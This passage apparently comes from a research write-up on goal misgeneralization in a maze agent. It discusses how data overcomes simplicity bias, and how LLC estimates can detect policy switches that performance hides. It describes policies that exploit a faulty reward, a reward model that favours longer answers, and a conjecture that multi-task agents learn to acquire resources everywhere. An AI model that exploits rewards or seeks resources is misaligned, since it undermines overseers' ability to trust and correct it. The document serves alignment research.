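The inequality also implies that enough data will overcome any difference in complexity, provided that the misaligned policy loses some reward in training. The amount of data needed depends on how often that loss occurs. If only 1% of episodes placed the cheese at random, the regret gap between the corner and cheese policies would shrink to 0.006, and the switch would move from 4,600 trajectories to about 420,000. If no episode did, the simpler policy would keep the higher posterior probability regardless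 of the amount of data. These numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts, because the formula predicted the timing of real runs poorly.

Their definition of misalignment assumes that the reward is correct. They count a policy as misaligned if its regret exceeds some allowed gap. But a policy that exploits a faulty reward can have no regret, and further training would strengthen the exploit. Elliott and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a reward model trained on human preferences learns a simple rule such as "longer answers are better", and a policy trained on that reward model amplifies the error.

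They also suggest that an agent trained on many tasks might learn to acquire resources everywhere, because one general habit could be simpler to encode than a separate strategy for each task. No measurements yet support this conjecture. The habit might equally need complex features to recognise what counts as a resource in each new environment. Determining which policy is simpler would require LLC estimates for such agents.

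One of their measurements could have a more direct use in detecting policy changes that the mouse's performance does not reveal. They estimated the LLC again using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the corner and cheese policies both have zero regret. The estimate often still spiked or abruptly changed slope when a network moved from one policy to the other, although it was much noisier, both within and between runs.
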